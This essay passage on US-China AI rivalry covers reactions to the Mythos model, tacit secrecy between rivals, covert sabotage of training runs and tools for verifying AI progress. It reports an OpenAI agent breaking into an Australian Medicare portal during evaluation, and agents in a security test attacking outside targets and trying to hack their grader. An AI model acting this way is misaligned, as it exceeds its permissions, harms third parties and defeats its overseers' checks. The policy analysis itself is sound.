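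In May, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing with AI on the agenda. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported that analysts thought the two leaders might discuss a hotline or limits on advanced models. But neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Mythos may have made both governments more willing to talk about AI, but they announced no commitments.

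By August, officials in Beijing feared that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon and asked why China couldn't have it for normal purposes, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report summarized in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* reports that the officials were also considering a list of countermeasures. Later that month, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, accused Washington of trying to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies, in a post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

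The strongest evidence of alarm is a signed article from September by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't claim anyone had used either model against China. A security minister also has reasons to stress foreign threats, and hacking was one of six AI risks Chen listed, the first being the danger to the government's own political security.

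It is harder to establish what Chinese organizations did. In June, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that security companies and leading universities were building AI agents and training specialists to counter such attacks. The day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk. The release came at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, so officials had probably been preparing the text for months. The framework is also guidance rather than law.

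### How soon did others catch up?

The first comparable model came from another American company, about three weeks after the announcement.

| Model | Date | Time since April 7 | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Tested by April 30 | 23 days | Solved a complex simulated attack built by the AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Late June | About 11 weeks | Beat Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios |
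| Sakana's Fugu Ultra | Late June | About 11 weeks | Its maker claimed Mythos-level performance, using other companies' models |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June | About 11 weeks | CAISI rated its cyber skills level with an American model from February |

Training and testing a frontier model takes longer than 23 days, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement and must already have been close behind. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that neither model should have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. Meserole runs an industry group that both Anthropic and OpenAI belong to, but the forecast was public long before Mythos.

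Anthropic's researchers called the same model's ability to build attacks a "step-change." Both descriptions can be right. If an attack needs five separate steps, a model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time completes only 3% of attacks, while one that succeeds 90% of the time completes 59%. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in completed attacks, and a foreign government that follows only general test scores might miss it.

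China took longer to catch up. GLM-5.2 was good at general tasks, but CAISI rated its hacking ability below that of Mythos Preview. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber skills, as Barry estimated, one should have matched Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. Moonshot released its strongest model in that period but deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so tests of the public version can't show whether China had caught up.

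Defenders seem to have used some of the time. By September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, and Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks. In *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic said that all but one of the misuse cases it described involved its weaker models. Those cases include only misuse that Anthropic caught, and the report does not cover what intelligence agencies may have done with Mythos.

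### Deterred, reassured, alarmed or spurred?

No rival visibly gave up the race, and Chinese companies kept releasing stronger models. There is also no public evidence of a preventive attack on Anthropic, but that is only weak evidence that the rivalry is safe, because such attacks would be rare even in a dangerous one.

Judging by the reported complaints, Anthropic's caution didn't reassure Beijing and may have alarmed it. From China's perspective, an American company had declared a model too dangerous for the public and then given it to the NSA. The June export controls could have made the danger look more real, because a government shutting off a popular American product is more convincing than a company praising its own model.

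The prediction that the announcement would cause alarm has the most support, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources and official rhetoric. The evidence that it spurred Chinese efforts is weaker. Chinese security companies appear to have reacted, but Chinese AI developers were already racing before April. In February, Anthropic had accused three of them of distilling its models. American chip controls, the dispute over distillation and the June order also gave Beijing reasons for anger unrelated to the April announcement.

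Anthropic also had financial reasons to impress people. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A foreign analyst reading the April announcement had to decide how much was warning and how much was advertising. A government making a similar announcement would have no shares to sell, but its rivals would more readily take it as a threat.

Nobody can know what would have happened if Mythos had been kept secret, but secrecy would probably have gained the United States little, because OpenAI's model revealed similar abilities 23 days later. The government would have had to silence OpenAI as well to hide the American lead for longer.

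## Can rivals tacitly keep each other's secrets?

A state that discovers a rival's secret may choose to help keep it. The political scientist Austin Carson studied such cases in *Secret Wars* (2018), a book about great powers that covertly joined other countries' wars. Carson calls this collusion, although the governments seldom discussed it. Another term is tacit mutual secrecy, which means that rivals hide a hostile act they both know about without explicitly agreeing to do so. If this worked in AI, a state that caught its rival sabotaging a laboratory could respond without a public crisis.

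### Why a victim might stay silent

By Fearon's reasoning, a government that detects a rival's covert act has good reason to expose it, since exposure reveals the rival's weaknesses and speeds up countermeasures. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), Carson answers that rivals also share an interest in keeping wars small, because modern war is so destructive, and that publicity makes this harder.

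Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theater. The two governments can see backstage, where one has sent pilots or weapons and the other's spies have noticed, while voters and most legislators see only the stage. If they learned the truth, they might demand retaliation that neither government wanted. Foreign publics matter too. Winter-Levy (2019) writes in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* that during the Spanish Civil War, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert role and adjusted its own to avoid strengthening hawks in Britain and France.

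By keeping quiet, a government also suggests to its rival that it still wants to keep a local war small. If both sides understand that great powers shouldn't openly fight each other in such a war, publicizing a breach of this limit suggests that the government no longer cares about the limit.

The secrecy needn't be complete. Russia kept denying that its troops were in eastern Ukraine after journalists had found them there. Carson argues that even a denial nobody believes can help, because it shows that the government still wants to limit the war.

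Silence is fragile when several parties know the secret, since any of them can break it. It may also depend on the stakes being modest. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the political scientist John Schuessler points out that the great powers in Carson's cases could tolerate losing. He wouldn't expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson replied that leaders also fear unintended escalation.

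By Carson's own count, the theory correctly explains 12 of 16 interventions in four wars. But Carson acknowledges that active combat is one of the most likely settings for this kind of secrecy, so the theory may explain a smaller share of cases elsewhere.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

*Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer, 1993) reports that Soviet fighter pilots fought Americans in the Korean War from November 1950 until it ended in July 1953. The Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people, including anti-aircraft crews. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft, though air forces tend to overcount.

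Stalin tried hard to hide the Soviet pilots who fought in the Korean War. In American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby describes them wearing Chinese uniforms and flying aircraft with Chinese markings. They had orders to stay away from territory held by United Nations forces, so that the Americans could not capture anyone who was shot down. They were also supposed to speak Korean on the radio, although *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble 2019), citing Carson's book, says they were supposed to use a set of memorized Chinese words. One veteran recalled that in their first real fight the pilots forgot the Chinese commands and most of their Russian apart from swear words.

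The Americans quickly worked out that they were fighting Soviet pilots. They heard Russian on the radio and knew that China had no trained fighter pilots. A former US Air Force linguist recalled in American Heritage that a small unit in Seoul monitored Soviet air force frequencies. By early 1952, American intelligence agencies had concluded that a "de facto air war" existed between United Nations and Soviet forces. The CIA thought that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved.

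The American government publicly blamed China. After a visit to the region, the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, declared that Communist China had become one of the world's major air powers. American pilots knew otherwise, according to The Washington Times (2003). Korean War Educator, a history website, quotes Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, as later explaining that if officials had disclosed the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation." The Soviet government said nothing about its pilots either, and the story began to come out only in the 1990s.

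Nitze's fear was reasonable. When Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, partly for publicly urging a wider war against China, many Americans sided with the general. But revealing a rival's secret involvement doesn't always lead the public to demand war. Preble, who is skeptical of Carson's theory, notes that after the Bush administration stopped concealing Iran's support for Iraqi insurgents in 2007, no popular movement for war with Iran emerged, even though those insurgents were killing American soldiers. This may be because Americans were tired of the Iraq war by then.

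It is harder to show that secrecy kept the Korean War from spreading. Stalin and Truman both wanted to avoid a world war and might have held back even if the Soviet pilots had been publicly exposed. American silence could reassure Stalin only if he realized that the Americans knew about the pilots, and his elaborate efforts to disguise them suggest that he at first hoped to fool the Americans. Still, silence left Truman free not to escalate, and publicity might have taken that choice from him.

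### Satellites that nobody mentioned

Tacit secrecy can also let rivals watch each other. Soviet radar had tracked American U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory since 1956, but Khrushchev made the flights an international scandal only in May 1960, after his forces shot one down. He gave President Eisenhower a way out by suggesting that subordinates might have ordered the flight without his knowledge. Eisenhower instead accepted responsibility, which Khrushchev found harder to tolerate than the spying itself, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

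In August 1960 the United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite. The Kennedy administration soon stopped discussing what its military satellites did. In 1962 Soviet diplomats demanded a ban on spying from space, but the Soviet Union began launching its own photographic satellites that year, and the diplomats dropped the demand in 1963. In the arms control agreements of 1972, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification," a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. Jimmy Carter was the first American president to publicly confirm that the United States photographed other countries from space, in 1978.

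The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated each other's spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles, and silence spared both governments from defending this tolerance at home. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1987), treated it as one of the unwritten rules that kept the superpowers from fighting. But the Soviet Union also had no easy way to stop the satellites and benefited from its own. A state leading in AI might quietly tolerate satellites over its data centers for similar reasons, but it has much less reason to tolerate a spy who might steal its methods.

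A rival may even help hide a weapons program. Carson and Allison Carnegie found that American officials kept quiet about some countries' nuclear programs, including Israel's, because they feared that publicity would prompt other countries to build weapons. If the leader's main rival discovered the nine-month model, it might likewise keep the secret, either to avoid pressure at home for a crash program or to avoid drawing third countries into the race.

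### When a training run fails

There is no publicly documented case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project. Carson's concluding chapter extends the theory to cyberconflict, though Winter-Levy thinks the book leaves much about it unexplained. MAIM's covert steps would depend heavily on how the victim reacted.

The victim might not recognize sabotage, because large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, or nearly eight a day, most of them caused by hardware. One more interruption, caused by a saboteur, would be hard to notice, and subtle damage to the training data might not interrupt the run. The makers of Stuxnet relied on similar confusion, since Iranian engineers could blame the centrifuge failures on poor manufacturing.

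A company that recognizes sabotage may still hide it to protect its share price or to avoid showing other attackers that its defenses are weak. Its government may also want silence, because a public accusation would lead people to ask how it planned to respond. But if the company hides the sabotage from its own government too, officials can't choose restraint, because they don't know there is anything to respond to.

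The government could also retaliate covertly. After Stuxnet, hackers linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks, and American officials privately saw this as retaliation. Carson observed in the roundtable that between Iran and the United States, a covert response can look like a wish to de-escalate, while an open one looks like an invitation to a wider conflict.

This restraint makes deterrence harder. Suppose, using the earlier rule for preventive attack, that sabotaging the leader has an expected benefit of 15 for the rival. The rival loses 5 by carrying out the sabotage and would lose another 30 if the leader secretly retaliated. It holds back only if it puts the chance of retaliation above one in three. If greater fear of the leader raises the benefit to 30, that chance has to exceed 83%. A rival that mistakes the leader's retaliation for bad luck has no reason to raise its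 estimate, so it may attack again.

The leader could make its retaliation obvious to the rival's government but not to the public, perhaps by causing a similar failure and then sending a private message. This might deter the rival, but it would not deter a third country that knew of neither attack. It would also make later accidents more dangerous. If a faulty chip caused one of the rival's training runs to fail, the rival might blame the leader and strike back, and the two could go on retaliating without anyone outside noticing.

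Another drawback, which Carson acknowledges, is that covert attacks become safer and therefore more tempting if states can expect their victims to keep quiet. Such silence might lead to more incidents, even though it keeps each one small.

### Companies can break the silence

The American government could order its pilots and intelligence officers in Korea to keep quiet. It has less control over AI companies, whose engineers talk to friends, change jobs and sometimes speak to journalists. Companies may also have to report attacks to investors or regulators. Outsiders can find evidence too. A security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in 2010 while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computers, so neither the attackers nor Iran chose when the world learned of it.

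Winter-Levy argues that satellite images, smartphones and private investigators have made covert acts harder to hide. Carson expects governments to rely more on open secrets, which officials refuse to confirm even when everyone knows about them. Refusing to confirm a secret might still work after a leak from an AI company, but it would protect leaders from public anger much less than a real secret would.

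An incident in Australia shows how badly governments and companies can coordinate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending during internal training and evaluation, and the agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. No government had ordered the break-in, and Australia is an American ally, so the case is useful here only for what it shows about how news of an AI incident spreads.

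Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the sequence from emails and text messages released in parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in and copies public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
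| September 11 | Government staff read the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The breach is public | 97 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told the government. It said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that Sam Altman didn't mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

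The government took another nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office. Meanwhile, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's announcement on September 24. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the same day that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained that OpenAI took "way too long."

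News of the breach then spread quickly. On September 28, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By October 6, its chief strategy officer was answering questions at a parliamentary inquiry (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The public AI Incident Database also lists the breach.

Tacit secrecy requires leaders to learn of an incident early enough to choose silence, and to trust everyone else who knows. Albanese's office learned of the breach only about five days before it became public, and a foreign company could have announced it at any time. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an American operation. A public apology from OpenAI might have helped show that it was an accident, but would have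 made the intrusion harder for Beijing to ignore.

Governments could probably keep a secret better than this incident suggests if they tried. Australia had little reason to hide the breach, whereas a sabotaged company might gladly cooperate with officials who asked it to keep quiet. Even so, silence about an attack on an AI company is more likely to last a few weeks than the four decades it lasted after Korea.

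### Hiding it from citizens but not from the enemy

During the Korean War, Moscow knew more about the fighting between Soviet and American pilots than most American voters. Preble's main objection to Carson's theory is that such secrecy also frees leaders from the people who are supposed to control them. A State Department memorandum advised keeping the freedom to take limited military action against Soviet forces without asking Congress to declare war. The secrecy also affected the families of missing airmen. The search for missing Americans and Russians helped bring the air war to light in the 1990s.

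Avoiding a world war is an unusually good reason for secrecy, but it may not be enough to make secrecy legitimate. Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity alone doesn't give a government the authority to keep secrets from its citizens. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) describes a conflict within democracy, since voters need information to hold their leaders accountable but their government may need secrecy to protect them.

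Carson has only a partial answer. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, summarized Carson's argument in a talk by calling secrecy a "necessary evil" when it saves millions of lives. In the roundtable, Carson suggested that a president could privately brief a congressional committee about covert retaliation, mainly to reassure hawkish legislators that the president was acting. Such a briefing would also let a few elected officials object. Jessica Weeks, another participant, warned that voters who later discovered a secret intervention might punish a leader for evading democratic checks, even if they would have supported the intervention.

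Preble also asks why governments should run such grave risks when little is at stake. This objection is weaker for a state that has suffered sabotage, because it didn't choose the confrontation. But its citizens may have a stronger claim to the truth than Americans had during the Korean War. Hiding a pilot's nationality didn't put people at home in immediate danger. If a saboteur has corrupted a model that hospitals and banks already use, hiding the attack leaves them relying on that model, and it would be very hard to warn them all in secret.

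## Can a leader prove something about its progress without giving it away?

A leader's statement alone proves little, whether it claims to be far ahead or promises restraint, because a weak or aggressive state would say the same. Such statements are more credible when the leader backs them with something a dishonest state would be unwilling to do. It can spend money in advance, such as on monitoring equipment for foreign inspectors. It can also arrange to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that its allies would remember. Or it can let the rival check the claim, though the rival may then learn more than the leader wanted to reveal.

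### Theorems as demonstrations

A leader can use mathematics to show its strength while revealing very little else. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Anyone with a computer, including in Beijing, can repeat the check. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is much easier than reading the whole proof.

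Lean can check a proof without a record of how it was found, so OpenAI could keep its weights and training methods secret. For the same reason, the check can't show that an AI did the work. A company could secretly hire mathematicians and credit their proof to its model, though that probably wouldn't have worked here, since specialists had failed to solve the problem for decades.

A foreign analyst can conclude that by November 24 OpenAI had a system able to solve at least one problem of this difficulty. Earlier, in May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, so outsiders had good evidence of what the model could do even though they couldn't use it. But an analyst can't learn from a published proof how much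 computing power it took, how much the staff helped, or whether the same model could break into a military network.

The analyst also doesn't see which problems the model failed to solve. Suppose a model can solve only 1% of hard open problems. If its developer tries it on 200 of them, there is an 87% chance that it solves at least one, and the developer can announce only the solved problems. If the rival chose five problems, the same model would have only a 5% chance of solving any of them. A leader that wants to prove general strength should therefore let its rival, or someone the rival trusts, set the questions.

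Cryptography would let the leader reveal even less. The leader could publish a digital fingerprint of a proof, as Anthropic did with its reports of software flaws, and release the proof a year later to show that it already had the proof when it published the fingerprint. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a skeptic that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, a system that produces such proofs for theorems written in Lean. In principle, a laboratory could prove that it had settled a famous conjecture without showing anyone the argument, although a long argument might take far too much computing.

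Under Green and Long's conditions, a theorem is almost ideal to reveal, because it exposes no weakness the rival could fix and the model that proved it can still prove others. But generals may not care about a theorem, and to deter an attack, a leader has to show something with military value, which usually gives the rival more help in preparing a defense.

### How much should inspectors see?

Proving restraint is harder, because the leader has to show that it isn't doing something. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms control agreement needs enough transparency for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Often no level of transparency meets both requirements.

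Two inequalities give a simplified version of the argument. Let t be the transparency of the inspected program, from 0 to 1, and suppose it also equals the chance of catching a cheat. The state keeps the agreement if

(1 − t) × G < t × P

where G is what it gains by cheating undetected and P is what it loses if caught. It accepts the inspections if

t × H < B

where H is the harm it would suffer if the other side saw everything, and B is what the agreement is worth to it. Together these require t to lie above G / (G + P) and below B / H. The table shows what happens when P is 60 and B is 20.

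| Situation | G | H | t must exceed | t must stay below | Can an agreement work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Inspections expose more | 60 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
| Cheating pays more | 300 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.80 | No |
| Cheating pays more, but inspections expose less | 300 | 20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Yes |

AI could easily move both limits in the wrong direction. If a secret project might bring a decisive strategic advantage, the gain from cheating (G) is enormous. If a laboratory tour reveals training methods or the location of power lines, the harm from inspection (H) is also large. Raising the penalty for cheating would help, but other states may be unable to punish a state that has already won.

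States have refused inspection for this reason before. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which might have encouraged an attack. Iraq had a similar complaint in the 1990s. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those services a month earlier.

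### The dead zone

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because of two features. Its military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors must examine them closely to find a violation. It is also built into so much of the economy and the armed forces that close examination exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. In the inequalities, the first feature increases the intrusion needed for a given level of detection, and the second raises H.

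Both problems are smaller for nuclear power. It occupies a few dedicated facilities, and an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They write that to verify limits on a general-purpose model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and how its owners use it.

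They would rather governments made military AI easier to recognize, and offer a precedent from rocketry. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both countries had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground. Outsiders could then tell the two apart, though nobody had made the change for that purpose.

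Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might carry a technical watermark or run on separate networks with distinct hardware. Companies would join so that they could sell to governments at a premium, keep access to valuable markets, and get public help with the cost of complying.

A marking scheme works well for states that want others to recognize their weapons, but a state that wants to cheat can leave the watermark off and give its generals a civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe's proposal also assumes that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time and that commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs public. A hidden lead would violate both assumptions. Clearer labels on drones also won't reassure a rival that mainly fears an unreleased general-purpose model.

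### Six tools

The last row of the inequality table suggests looking for tools that catch cheating while exposing less. Some of these tools are much closer to use than others.

| Tool | What the rival learns | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute declarations | How a company divides its computing power | Detailed designs | Mislabeled work and undeclared sites |
| Chip-based monitoring | Whether chips did what their owner declared | Research, with new chip features needed | Chips outside the scheme |
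| Outside evaluation | Experts' conclusions about models and safeguards | In use at Anthropic | A rival may not trust the experts |
| AI-assisted inspection | Answers to agreed questions | An idea | Nobody can fully vouch for the inspector |
| Private notification | Whatever the leader chooses to say | Available now | No independent check |
| Incident hotline | That an accident has happened | US–China steps announced in September | Officials may not call or answer |

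*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed plan for compute declarations. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it involved and how many chip-hours it took. Auditors would see the log, while the public would see only the totals. In the paper's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing power to make its models more capable. A company that is slowing down uses 20% for that and 51% to serve customers. From the totals, a rival could see the change without learning what any experiment was for.

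Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percentage points. Even if the true share in their example were 26% instead of 20%, the company would still have cut its capabilities work by 61%. But auditors can check only the chips they know about, and most states could hide some. Algorithmic progress also makes each hidden chip more useful, as remarks by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish about Claude's training suggest.

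The labels are another weak point, because an engineer can describe almost any experiment as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting all of a company's work as capabilities research would leave nothing to dispute, but would discourage companies from using spare chips for safety. They prefer a narrower definition that leans toward overcounting, and would leave out work that needs little computing power. Leaving that work out is risky if a small experiment can yield a method that saves a great deal of computing later.

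Chip-based monitoring would check such declarations against the hardware. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and compare them with the owner's training records, rerunning small parts of the training to confirm that the records were real. If the owner used 1% of its chips for a secret run, inspectors could check just 300 chips at random and have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used for it. This assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips, which requires tracking them from the factory onward, and that nobody has tampered with the part that stores the fingerprints.

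Outside evaluators can examine the models directly, but Cotra doubts that they have much to verify yet, because companies don't make standardized, falsifiable claims about safety. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and training may just have taught it to do well on the available tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence on the speed of its research, found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. An honest expert may therefore have no clear answer to give a foreign government.

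An AI inspector might one day check a leader's claim without exposing its secrets. Both states would examine a model in advance and send it into the laboratory, where it would read the code and records, answer one agreed question, and be erased. The question would have to be narrow and the visits few, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Each side would also worry that the other had planted a hidden instruction in the inspector or fed it false records. The behavior of recent models is another reason for caution. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents in a security test attacked outside targets and tried to hack the program grading them.

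Private notification and hotlines need no new technology. In September 2026, the White House announced steps toward an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network by accident, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack, without revealing anything about the model's training. The call would be most convincing if it came before China had detected the intrusion. But a government can refuse to answer in a crisis, when a hotline is most needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

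### Promising not to trample

Mueller lists reassurance, along with denial and punishment, as a way to avert an attack on an AI program, and several writers have tried to say what reassurance would involve. Patell and Guest focus on the fear of being "trampled," that is, the fear that the leader would use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy another country's independence. To reassure rivals, the leader would try to convince them that it wouldn't do this even if it could.

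Most of the usual signals are too weak to be convincing. A public promise binds a government only if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. An aggressive leader could therefore behave well until it had the advantage.

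Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible. Other options include rules requiring a model to respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents an AI from acquiring certain abilities. The rules would be easy to write and publish. But a government that controlled the weights could retrain the model, so the rules would reassure a rival only if there were also some way to detect or prevent retraining. Patell and Guest admit that the strongest guarantees they discuss depend on technology that doesn't exist.

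They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Under the rule for preventive attack, with the earlier numbers, a rival attacks if it puts the chance of being at the leader's mercy above 40%. Suppose it puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 50%, and the leader's conduct persuades it that there is a one-in-three chance the leader wouldn't abuse that advantage. The chance that the leader gains the advantage and abuses it is then 33%, so the rival holds back. A rival that was 90% sure of the advantage would still put that chance at 60% and attack. Reassurance therefore works best early, before the leader has proved how strong it is.

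Mazarr offers mutual restraint as an alternative to MAIM and calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium." The two states would promise not to attack each other's AI and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. The leader would also use its new capabilities sparingly, so that it doesn't seem intent on subjugating anyone. This restraint would be a better signal than a promise, because the leader would be giving up real opportunities. Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so the proposal also relies on resilience.

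The weakest part of the plan is its assumption that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps. Mazarr says a single clear threshold could change both sides' behavior, and some evidence since then points toward faster change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has reasons to say this, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's research was running at nearly twice its earlier speed points the same way.

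### Slowing down where others can see it

In the September essay, Amodei proposes three steps to give safety research time to catch up. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei made Anthropic's commitment to evaluators unconditional, so the company takes on some burden whether or not its competitors follow.

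In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race whose pace it wants to influence, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The November sequel partly answers this by calling for legislation, including mandatory tests, evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. The suspicion remains that a leader will favor rules it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

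The plan also depends on the size of the national lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei as holding that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Yet he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. If David Sacks was right that the lead was six to nine months, the United States would use up all of it and still fall short. American companies would also have to know how far ahead they really are, counting models that Chinese companies haven't released. If they overestimated their lead, they would slow down too much and fall behind. Chinese secrecy therefore gives the United States a reason not to slow down at all.

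Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might make China think its chance to act is running out. A visible slowdown could weaken that impression if Chinese officials believed it. They would have reason to doubt a slowdown that American companies planned to end as soon as China caught up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. A pause would be a credible signal because a state that was only pretending to want an agreement would lose part of its lead every month. But China would need to verify that research had stopped inside the laboratories as well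 as in public. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

### A shared measure of progress

Any agreement on the pace of AI development needs a measure of progress that both sides accept. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward, including an unreleased one. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's Kaplan replied on December 4 with his company's loss curve and some doubts.

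oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's examples of how much loss misses by leaving out the second stage of training. They use a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

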